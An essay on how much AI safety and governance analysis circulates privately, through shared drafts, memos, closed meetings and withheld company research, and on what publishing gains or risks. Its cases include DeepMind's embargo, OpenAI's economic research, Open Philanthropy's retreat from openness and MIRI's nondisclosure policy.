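# Private Memos, Closed Meetings and Unpublished Research in AI Safety and Governance: What Is Gained and What Is Lost

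## What counts as a non-public channel, and why it matters for knowledge

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, and AI governance is the work of building rules and institutions to steer them. Much of the analysis behind both is never made public. Suppose a researcher writes a twelve-page strategy memo arguing that a large foundation should spend less on technical research and more on training government staff. She sends it to thirty people she has chosen: programme officers at the foundation, colleagues at other institutes, two employees of AI companies and a former official. They debate it in margin comments for two weeks. Partly because of the memo, the foundation moves several million dollars at the next grant round, but nobody publishes the memo. The groups that lose money see the decision but not the reasoning, and an economist elsewhere who would have spotted a bad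 estimate in the memo never learns that it exists.

A non-public channel is any route by which analysis reaches chosen readers but not the public. These channels differ in how many people receive the analysis, who chooses them, and what they are allowed to repeat.

### The channels and their readers

The most informal channel is the shared draft, an online document that its author opens to chosen readers, usually by sending a link to people whose criticism she wants. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a question on the web forum LessWrong, the researcher Wei Dai observed that drafts on AI safety attracted long discussions, including from people who almost never wrote on public forums. Readers of the finished article do not see that discussion. An author may leave out an objection because she disagrees with it or to keep the piece short, and the objection then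 remains only in the comments on a draft that few people can open. Access depends on acquaintance and sometimes on luck. Dai got into a couple of important drafts only after hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation.

A private memo to a funder or an official may have a single reader. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, wrote in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that 70% of the organisation's work is invisible, and described that work as memos and letters to one policymaker at a time. Such a memo might tell a ministerial adviser that a measure carries little political risk, because another official document already uses the same framing. The result can be public even when the advice is not. For example, CeSIA says it helped add questions about whistleblower protection to the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework under which AI developers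 report on their practices.

Staff at AI companies write up experiments, forecasts and test results for their team or the whole firm. This work may depend on systems that outsiders cannot use. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the two companies issued a joint statement in December 2026 about cryptographic weaknesses that their unreleased models had found. An outside cryptographer could check such a result from the write-up, but would also need the model to repeat the search that produced it.

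Companies also report to regulators and other government bodies in confidence. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 established a classified framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. Officials with the right clearance read this material and may pass it on to allies. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of one recent encryption discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

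The last type of channel is the closed convening, an invitation-only meeting whose organisers do not publish the papers or discussions in full. Many run under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank. RFF's *Chatham House Rule* dates it to 1927. Chatham House's official wording lets participants use the information they receive but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. A guest may write afterwards that someone at the meeting expects AI to automate most programming within two years, but not that the speaker works for Google. The rule allows participants to repeat what was said, though people sometimes mistake it for a promise of silence. It leaves readers unable to judge the speaker's expertise and interests. Organisers who want more secrecy can hold the meeting "off the record".

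### Not yet published, withheld, or never written up

"Unpublished" is a loose word for all this, because it covers three quite different situations.

Some work is private only until it is published. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* sets out Richard Ngo's side of a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard it is to make advanced AI do what people intend. The text began as a Google Doc that Ngo shared during the debate, and the public version came later, with the margin comments still attached.

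Other work is usable, but somebody has decided to withhold it. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December 2026 that the encryption discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. According to Martin, Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He referred questions about why the details were secret to the US National Security Agency.

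A good deal of reasoning is never written down, even when nobody means to hide it. In a public update, *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (2023), a co-leader of that team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities warned readers that the text left out most of the reasoning for the team's choices because there had been no time to write it.

The remedies differ. A deadline may be enough to get a draft published, but a withheld result needs someone to weigh the harm of releasing it, and unwritten reasoning needs someone to be paid for the time it takes to write it down. Outsiders, though, find the three hard to tell apart, and work can move from one category to another. Dai noted that many drafts come out long after their first readers saw them, or never. An outsider who heard about the thirty-reader memo could not tell whether its author was still revising it, had promised the foundation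 to keep it private, or had moved on.

### What publication does for knowledge

Once a text is public, its author no longer chooses its critics, and strangers can find errors that friends missed. The sociologist Robert Merton counted the open sharing of findings and "organised scepticism" among the norms of science. Navaie (2026) applies both norms to AI safety in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that safety claims should rest on a record that independent reviewers and affected communities can inspect and contest. A commenter on *The invisible side of AI governance*, who works in French AI policy, made the same point about private advice, saying it has "no correction loop" because nobody criticises it, nobody sees it fail and no reputation suffers. This is slightly overstated, since the policymaker who receives a memo can push back, and so can thirty invited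 readers. But readers chosen by the author may well share the author's blind spots. Thrasymachus, a LessWrong user who defended private drafts in reply to Dai, acknowledged that a chosen network can become an echo chamber.

Strangers need checkable claims, meaning claims whose evidence and reasoning a competent outsider can examine. Two announcements in the encryption affair show the difference. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the company had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. Specialists could read the argument, and many promptly disputed its importance. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in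 use, but did not say what the discoveries were. Specialists could not examine that claim, so they could only decide how far to trust the agencies.

It was unclear at first whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's paper. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. It also reported that the AI companies had by then confirmed the flaws. The claim therefore had substance, but for several days the public had no way to check it.

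Publication lets outsiders check research, but they often do not. In a pilot study of ten published papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. The sample was small, and one person coded all the papers. By Navaie's confidence interval, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%.

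Others can also build on what they can read. *Why I prefer public conversations* (2012) describes public discussion as a public good that benefits people who took no part in it, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that corresponding with one person takes as much time as addressing thousands. The discussion around a text matters as well as the text itself. *The problem with Google Docs*, by one of the original developers of that software, argues that good information on AI is hard to find partly because documents are separated from the conversations about them. Someone who has only the document may spend a month on an idea that a commenter had already refuted in a paragraph.

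A less obvious benefit is that people learn what others know. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the researcher sends her memo to thirty people separately, each knows what it says but not who else knows, so it is not common knowledge even among the thirty. A programme officer who receives it may then hesitate to act on it for fear of acting alone, and the other twenty-nine may hesitate for the same reason.

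A theorem supports the intuition that private circulation matters for belief as well as for action. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree if their current estimates are common knowledge between them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that real people seldom have the same priors, and that it is difficult to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. Private circulation adds to the second difficulty, since analysts cannot correct their own estimates using one they have never heard of.

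### When publishing can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard because the danger lies in the specifics. With an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without specifics, as when merely knowing that a fission bomb is possible helps someone who wants to build one. Discussing material already in print can also create an attention hazard by directing an attacker to the most promising of many options.

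A partial disclosure can carry some of the risk of a full one. Whitehouse withheld the data but released part of the idea when he confirmed that a valid discovery existed. Saying nothing also carries a risk, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth pursuing. Bostrom catalogued such harms but did not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

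It also matters who decides. When any one of several people can act alone, the person who most overrates the action determines whether it happens, so it happens too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing it is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

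Their model puts numbers on it. Each of N people estimates the value of an action, and each estimate equals the true value V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If the action is in fact harmful, so that V is negative, one person wrongly judges it beneficial with probability 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

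Suppose releasing the researcher's memo would do harm (V = −1), and readers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single reader would favour release about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one reader favours it is about 50% with four readers and over 99% with thirty.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and one large error among many honest ones is enough to cause the problem. The calculation assumes that readers err independently and act on their own judgement, whereas real recipients talk to each other and keep promises. The problem also occurs in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person decides. If each of five co-authors can veto publication, useful work will go unpublished too often. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, notes that the original authors concede that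 the historical record does not support their remedy, which is to discourage people from acting alone.

### Three positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what should be published. Some think analysts should develop their ideas privately with chosen readers and publish only what is finished and safe to release. Others would publish by default and require a specific reason for withholding anything. Advocates of graded disclosure take a middle position and would give different readers different amounts of the record, from full access for a few to a redacted version for everyone.

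## How much of the work is private

Nobody has a full count of the private work done on AI safety and governance, because those responsible for the drafts, memos, internal reports and meetings have mostly chosen not to list them. Outsiders have to work from partial evidence: one reader's impression of some drafts, a few leaked memos, what present and former employees have told reporters, and counts of the papers that companies did release. Most of this evidence shows that private work exists, and some shows that it mattered in a particular case, but it is much weaker evidence of how much there is.

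### Shared drafts

In the 2019 LessWrong question about private Google Docs, Wei Dai roughly estimated that shared drafts on AI safety often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for AI alignment research. Some of those comments only pointed out typos, but Dai thought that plenty of real discussion remained and that many of the comments were not reflected in the final text.

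This was an impression, not a count, and it covered only the drafts Dai could access. Sending a draft to chosen readers is also a request for comments, which a forum post may not be. Comments attached to a single line tend to be short, so comparing the number of comments overstates the drafts' advantage. Still, the difference was tenfold, so even if four-fifths of the eighty comments were typo corrections and one-line remarks, the remaining sixteen would be twice as many as the public post received.

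Thrasymachus, who defended private drafts in that discussion, pointed out that a critic can rework a private comment and post it publicly once the article is out. Another participant replied that in practice people don't. Neither gave figures, and the exchange is seven years old, so it is weak evidence of what people do in 2026.

### "The Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, wrote a text called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and showed it to a few people. He described it in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had still not published it, though he thought he probably should for historical reasons. He also mentioned other documents that he had shown to almost no one.

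The document's date has to come from Amodei's memory. In 2023 he could not recall whether he wrote it just before or just after the June 2017 paper on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *Dario Amodei*, a second interview with Patel from early 2026, he said that he already held the hypothesis in 2017 and that GPT-1, an early language model OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out when he wrote the document. The safest date is therefore 2017 or 2018.

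The hypothesis was that clever new methods matter much less to AI progress than a handful of basic ingredients. Amodei remembers listing seven, which he gave in 2026 as computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at large scale, and two conditions related to numerical stability. His 2023 list had no separate entry for length of training. It included the size of the model and "symmetries", meaning how well a network's structure suits its data, and he could not remember the seventh item. The difference is minor, but nobody without the document can tell which list is right. The computer scientist Rich Sutton published a very similar argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Amodei describes as basically the same hypothesis.

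Dai, one of the people who read Amodei's document, formed a view of his thinking about safety from it, but discussing that view in public seemed to Dai like bad etiquette. By 2023 it seemed acceptable, because the document had become a historical curiosity and plenty of information about Anthropic's position on safety was public. Dai also recalls that the document was one of the main triggers for the 2019 question about Google Docs. The people who answered that question discussed private drafts in general, without knowing which one had helped prompt it.

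Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion, partly out of doubt that its key people would be careful enough about safety. By Dai's account, Anthropic had invited a number of other people from the same intellectual circles. Any of them who had not seen the document had to decide without it, though reading it might have reassured some of them. The silence also made it harder for Dai to prove that safety had been the real reason for declining. When a LessWrong reader later asked for proof, the earliest statement Dai could point to was a comment from 2023.

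Amodei's interviews confirm that the document existed and had few readers, but not Dai's interpretation of it, which rests on one person's recollection. A single case cannot show how common such documents are, but this one shows that even an accurate count of private texts would be a poor measure of their importance, since a document with a handful of readers can matter more than a hundred drafts that nobody acted on.

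### Memos, advice and closed meetings

Private advice is harder to observe than drafts, because the adviser and the recipient may be the only people who know of it. A co-founder of CeSIA estimated that 70% of its work is invisible, and such estimates are rare. The figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole field, because it is one organisation's description of itself, and a group that spends its time advising policymakers will have a higher share of invisible work than a university laboratory.

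Memos to a company's own staff occasionally leak. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, reported that Amodei frequently writes long notes to Anthropic's employees and that they almost never leak. Heath found two exceptions, one from the summer of 2025 about seeking investors in the Middle East and one from early 2026 about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. These two leaks give a minimum number of private memos but don't show how many there are. They are also unlikely to be typical, because people leak what will interest a newspaper, and a careful memo on testing a model for deception probably won't.

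Sometimes the conclusion of private advice becomes public while the analysis does not. Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He said the gaps were substantial and that he had already told the company's executives and board a fair amount about where they were, but he did not list them in the post.

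Outsiders can at best count closed meetings, such as the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, and confidential reports to regulators. Counts of briefings are similarly limited, because an institute's annual report would list a ten-minute call and a forty-page memo that changes a law as one briefing each.

### What company staff report

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), the newspaper described a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, which produces text and images. The changes particularly affected work that could expose a product's weaknesses or give away valuable techniques.

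The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Two people with knowledge of the matter said researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). A current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing its Transformer papers now. The Transformer came from Google, and every major competitor has since built on it.

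DeepMind did not deny that its policies were changing. It replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. The number of papers affected is unknown. An embargo is also milder than a refusal to publish, because it only delays a paper by six months. The delay may matter very little to historians, though it may matter a great deal to competitors.

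According to Nolan, the data company Zeki suggested that the stricter rules helped drive researchers away. DeepMind hired about twelve research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. But the departures are weak evidence about the rules, because the staff Nolan interviewed also blamed better offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

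*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS research training programme, collects conflicting accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects when trying to publish research that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee remembered the Superalignment team, since disbanded, as mostly free to publish.

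Much of this could be true at once, because French-Owen was describing all safety work, most of it on practical problems such as hate speech, abuse and self-harm, whereas Gao was talking about a smaller body of research on extreme risks. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects, 20 of them on extreme risks, and publishes 15 of those 20 but only 20 of the other 80. It would then publish three-quarters of its research on extreme risks, while 65% of its safety work overall would remain private. Some of the disagreement may also reflect differences between individuals. Gao acknowledged being unusual and said that an average colleague attempting the same work might feel more pressure.

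A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that approval had come to require more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If that is right, these changes affect which findings the public sees as well as how many. A policy team that discovers a danger before anyone knows what to do about it would have the most trouble publishing when outside help would be most useful.

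In conversations with the essay's author, two Anthropic researchers described a more relaxed approach to publishing. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said staff were very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The author suspects that most unpublished safety research stays unpublished for such ordinary reasons, including lack of time and results too small to make a paper. That seems plausible, but it is a guess based on a few conversations with people who were willing to talk.

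An unpublished result may also be known to more than one company. The essay's author heard from a former OpenAI employee that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and certain advances in AI capabilities. Researchers at several rival companies can therefore know about a finding that academics have never heard of.

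### OpenAI's research on jobs and the economy

The most detailed dispute about a company's unpublished findings concerns OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as lost jobs. Four sources told WIRED that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left over the issue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

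OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied both disruption and benefits. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also "build solutions", because it was putting AI into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the results. His message fits the former policy researcher's complaint about problems without solutions, but corroborates it only partly, because that researcher was anonymous and may also have been one of WIRED's sources.

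Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control. That reporting line is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that anyone blocked a particular paper. Landymore, eWeek and Gizmodo were all retelling WIRED's reporting, so their stories come from a single investigation.

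Both sides could be describing the same facts. A team can publish more than before and still hold back its least welcome results. Suppose it completes ten studies, five finding that AI saves workers time and five finding that it destroys jobs, and the company releases all five of the first kind and one of the second. Six of the ten studies are public, but five of those six are favourable, compared with half of all ten. A second company with the same findings could release three of each kind, publishing just as much without misrepresenting the balance. Withholding a large share of mostly routine work may therefore mislead outsiders much less than withholding a small share chosen for its conclusions.

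Brundage had made a broader complaint about publication when he left OpenAI the year before. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported him as saying that the company had increasingly restricted his published research. Brundage himself wrote, more mildly, that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He considered some constraints reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased and more independent, and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He could not say which reason mattered most.

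OpenAI responded warmly, and according to Brundage it offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work. His case is good evidence that review can discourage a senior researcher who accepts it in principle. He named no suppressed finding, so his case doesn't show what the public missed.

Pressure can discourage publication even without a rule. Meyer recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised Helen Toner, then a member of the company's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. He did so after the paper was published, so his criticism kept nothing from the public. But an employee who heard about it might reasonably decide not to start a similar paper, leaving no record for a journalist to find.

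### Counting the papers that do come out

Published papers are far easier to count than private work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers took the papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. Companies contributed to 383 and universities to 795.

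Most comparisons split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there. By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities published 3,578, but the company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the university papers. Google DeepMind accounted for 969 of the company papers, OpenAI for 64 and Anthropic for 62.

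Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that output fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it has turned from pure research towards its Gemini products. They cite the Financial Times story for the first explanation, so that explanation is not independent of the newspaper's sources, although their count is. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* says that companies in the industry in 2026 are keeping research private that they might once have shared.

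Even a sharp fall in publications cannot reveal how much is unpublished. If a company completes W pieces of research and publishes P of them, the private share is

1 − P/W.

We can find P by counting papers, but only the company can know W. The same P is consistent with very different values of W, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Research completed (W) | Published (P) | Private share |
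|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Same research, stricter review | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| Less research, same review | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Much more research, stricter review | 400 | 120 | 70% |

In the second and third rows, publications fall by the same amount, but secrecy increases in only one of them. In the last row, both publications and the private share rise, so an outsider who saw only the published column would think that company had become more open.

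DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by roughly 27% a year since 2022, according to W. Zeki's figures, which Nolan reports. If DeepMind's output of papers had held steady over a year, papers per employee would have fallen by about 21%, and Strauss and colleagues found that output fell. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. So publications per employee have very probably dropped. Greater secrecy would cause that, but so would moving people from research to products, and these figures cannot separate the two.

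Gaps in the subjects that companies publish on are just as ambiguous. Strauss and colleagues credited the companies with 8 papers on misinformation and universities with 53. For behavioural problems such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users), the counts were 6 and 16. None of the behavioural papers from either group covered addiction or the relationships that users form with AI. Strauss and colleagues interpret these gaps as neglect, and they may be right, but a company may instead have studied a subject closely without publishing the results. Companies hold user logs, incident reports and internal test results that academics cannot see.

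The count is incomplete even for published work. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks. Their data show 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, and appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions that alone has about 13,000. If outside researchers can miss a paper this widely cited, they have little chance of estimating how many internal reports exist.

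A company could supply much of the missing information without releasing any withheld papers, by stating how many papers its staff submitted for publication review each year and how many it approved, delayed or refused. Such figures from DeepMind would show whether its embargo affects a few papers or hundreds. They would not include papers that researchers never submit because they expect a refusal, or results that stay in chat messages because nobody had time to write them up.

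## The case for working in private

Some authors keep their work private because they think this makes it better, and others because they think publishing it would be dangerous. Someone who only wants frank criticism of a draft can still publish the final version, but someone who believes an idea is dangerous may never want to publish it, however good the draft becomes.

### Candour and quality

Thrasymachus, who preferred to work in private drafts, gave the fullest defence of them in the replies to Wei Dai's 2019 question, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*. Thrasymachus argued that an author usually knows who can improve a piece of work, so showing it to everyone will almost certainly lower the average quality of the comments. Someone who sends a draft also implicitly promises to take the recipient's criticism seriously. A stranger who comments on a public post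 gets no such promise, and may not want to spend an hour on a careful objection that the author could ignore.

The average is not quite the right measure, though, because an author could post a draft publicly, invite the same experts to comment there, and skip the bad comments. The argument therefore depends on how long sorting the comments takes and on whether good critics are less willing to speak in public. Several other replies gave reasons why they might be.

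One reason to work in private is that public writing leaves a permanent record. Thrasymachus wanted friends to catch an embarrassing mistake before it went online, where archives would preserve it and hostile readers could use it as evidence of a serious fault in the author. Critics have the same worry about their comments. ESRogs, another LessWrong user, guessed that people don't want to go on the record with a passing thought, especially if they represent an organisation. An employee of an AI company might tell an author privately that her forecast looks too slow, but not say so on a forum, where readers could take the remark as the company's view.

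Public comments also take more work. Lukas_Gloor, another user, estimated that polishing a comment takes three to five times as long as writing a rough one, which often removed the motivation to comment at all. Friends who read "AIs might do this" in a shared document know that the writer is only raising a possibility, but strangers may take it for a confident prediction, so the public version needs qualifications that are tedious to write. If a rough comment takes five minutes, a reader with an hour can leave twelve in a private draft but only two to four in public. That would explain a good part of the tenfold difference Dai reported, if people spend the same amount of time on both.

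Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, thought that trust mattered more than secrecy for many documents. In public, a loosely worded remark attracts people who miss its point or want to embarrass the speaker. The speaker must then either argue about a side issue or stay silent and appear to be avoiding a critic. His colleague habryka proposed as a general rule that collaborative conversation requires trust, and that a discussion usually becomes only about as collaborative as the two participants who trust each other least will allow.

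If that is right, the number of readers matters, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose any two people have a 99% chance of trusting each other enough for a frank exchange. An author and five readers form 15 pairs, so the chance that every pair has enough trust is 0.99^15, or about 86%. An author and thirty readers form 465 pairs, and the chance falls below 1%. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but an author's friends often know one another, so candour probably declines more slowly. Still, a private draft sent to many readers may be much less frank than one sent to a few.

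Private documents are also easier to revise. Raemon observed that a public post feels final, so a second version seems odd, whereas the author of a shared document can rewrite it as comments arrive. The method also works for plans. Andrew Critch, whom Raemon described as a strong advocate of it, encourages people to write a plan down and show it to one or two readers as a basic check, then to several more with different perspectives. By the end, some of the people who helped shape the plan may be ready to carry it out.

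Thrasymachus derived a division of labour from these advantages. Small networks refine early work, where mistakes do little harm. Authors publish later, and by doing so vouch with their reputations that the work is worth a stranger's time. Public debate can then be fairly adversarial, because both sides have already refined their positions. The public benefits only if the work is eventually published, and according to Dai it often isn't.

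Dai found commenting on shared drafts more stressful than commenting in public, because a foolish remark might mean no more invitations, and because the other readers were sometimes strangers Dai wanted to impress. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had felt the same, though not strongly or often. Raemon said Dai's account had significantly changed their view, and concluded that privacy probably helps authors more reliably than it helps commenters. All of this evidence comes from people describing their own habits. Experiments and meeting records can test these claims more strictly.

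### Open Philanthropy's retreat from openness

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, came to favour private criticism after years of seeking criticism publicly. In a 2007 blog post, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky accused foundations that kept their data and reasoning confidential of "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". At the time, he thought a funder should explain its reasoning to as many people as possible and invite them all to respond, because useful knowledge was so widely spread that nobody could predict who would have it.

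In 2014, Open Philanthropy's *Challenges of Transparency* explained that writing about a grant also meant writing about the organisation that received it, and that staff had sometimes spent weeks or months negotiating the text. But those negotiations often corrected important mistakes in the funder's own understanding, and the post concluded that openness was still worthwhile.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that the reasons behind the funder's decisions had become much harder to set out. He had spent more than 70 hours, on top of other staff's time, on two blog posts about why the risks of advanced AI were an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because the full case depended on many long conversations with experts. Readers who had only the outline could offer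 little useful criticism, and most of the funder's critical feedback came from specialists.

A change in procedure had also made publishing more work. Programme officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant to colleagues and explained it to the public. The organisation later assigned the public version to other staff, which freed the officers for their main work but meant that the public text no longer had any internal use.

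Karnofsky also worried that, in controversial areas, the opponents of a group working on policy could read about its plans and prepare for them. They might harass the funder, or the public might misunderstand it. On AI, he expected some people to see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others to see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident. Open Philanthropy therefore stopped writing in detail about every grant, though it would usually still publish the date, amount and recipient.

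In a follow-up essay, *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky wrote that after nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the funder's mind. This surprised him most. The funder received plenty of valuable criticism, but it came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and tended to have some relationship with the staff. Careless public writing could damage those relationships and leave the funder with worse feedback.

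This is better evidence than most of the replies to Dai, because Karnofsky had believed the opposite and put years of work into it. But he was relying on memory rather than a count, and he allowed that outside critics may often have been right while his organisation failed to learn from them. He also thought his view had changed partly, though not mainly, for a less flattering reason. He had valued public debate when he was an outsider short of information, and valued it less once he could get what he needed privately.

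Public criticism looks less useful than it is for two other reasons. First, by Karnofsky's account, readers contributed little in the later years partly because the funder no longer gave them the full argument, so we can't tell from their silence what they would have found in it. Second, some of the valued insiders were once strangers. Karnofsky wrote that public writing attracted people who shared the organisation's approach and who could later become informed critics and influence its views. If one of them later finds a serious error in a private conversation, public writing deserves some of the credit.

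His assessment also dealt mainly with what Open Philanthropy gained. People who replied to *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* said that they read its reports first when starting on a new subject, and that one report had saved months of research. Another respondent argued that an organisation gains less from publishing as it becomes more expert, while everyone else gains more. If so, a funder that considers only its own interests will publish less just as its knowledge becomes most useful to others.

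The funder, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has since moved further in the same direction. According to its post *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and even wrote about the possible downsides of new hires, but this "radical transparency didn't scale well". The post describes openness as one value among several and no longer the centre of the organisation's identity.

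According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of Coefficient Giving's funds now has a public database that lists the vast majority of its grants, usually within a few months. The funder rarely omits a grant, and does so when publicity could endanger the recipients, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. Until mid-2025 it also produced a page for most grants with a short summary of the recipient's work. In September 2026 it announced a Substack newsletter as the "front page" for selected writing by its staff. Outsiders can therefore usually find out who received money and read what the staff think about a field, but they cannot count on an explanation of how those views relate to the grants.

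### Hazard control

The second argument is about information hazards, and Karnofsky's concern that opponents might read a group's plans was a mild version of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, applied the argument to its whole research programme in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep them internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that no prominent AI research group had done this before.

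MIRI was pursuing what Soares calls "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old, he was confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. Later mathematicians worked out clearer concepts that an ordinary student can now learn. MIRI hoped to bring similar clarity to questions such as how to aim a very powerful AI system at a chosen goal.

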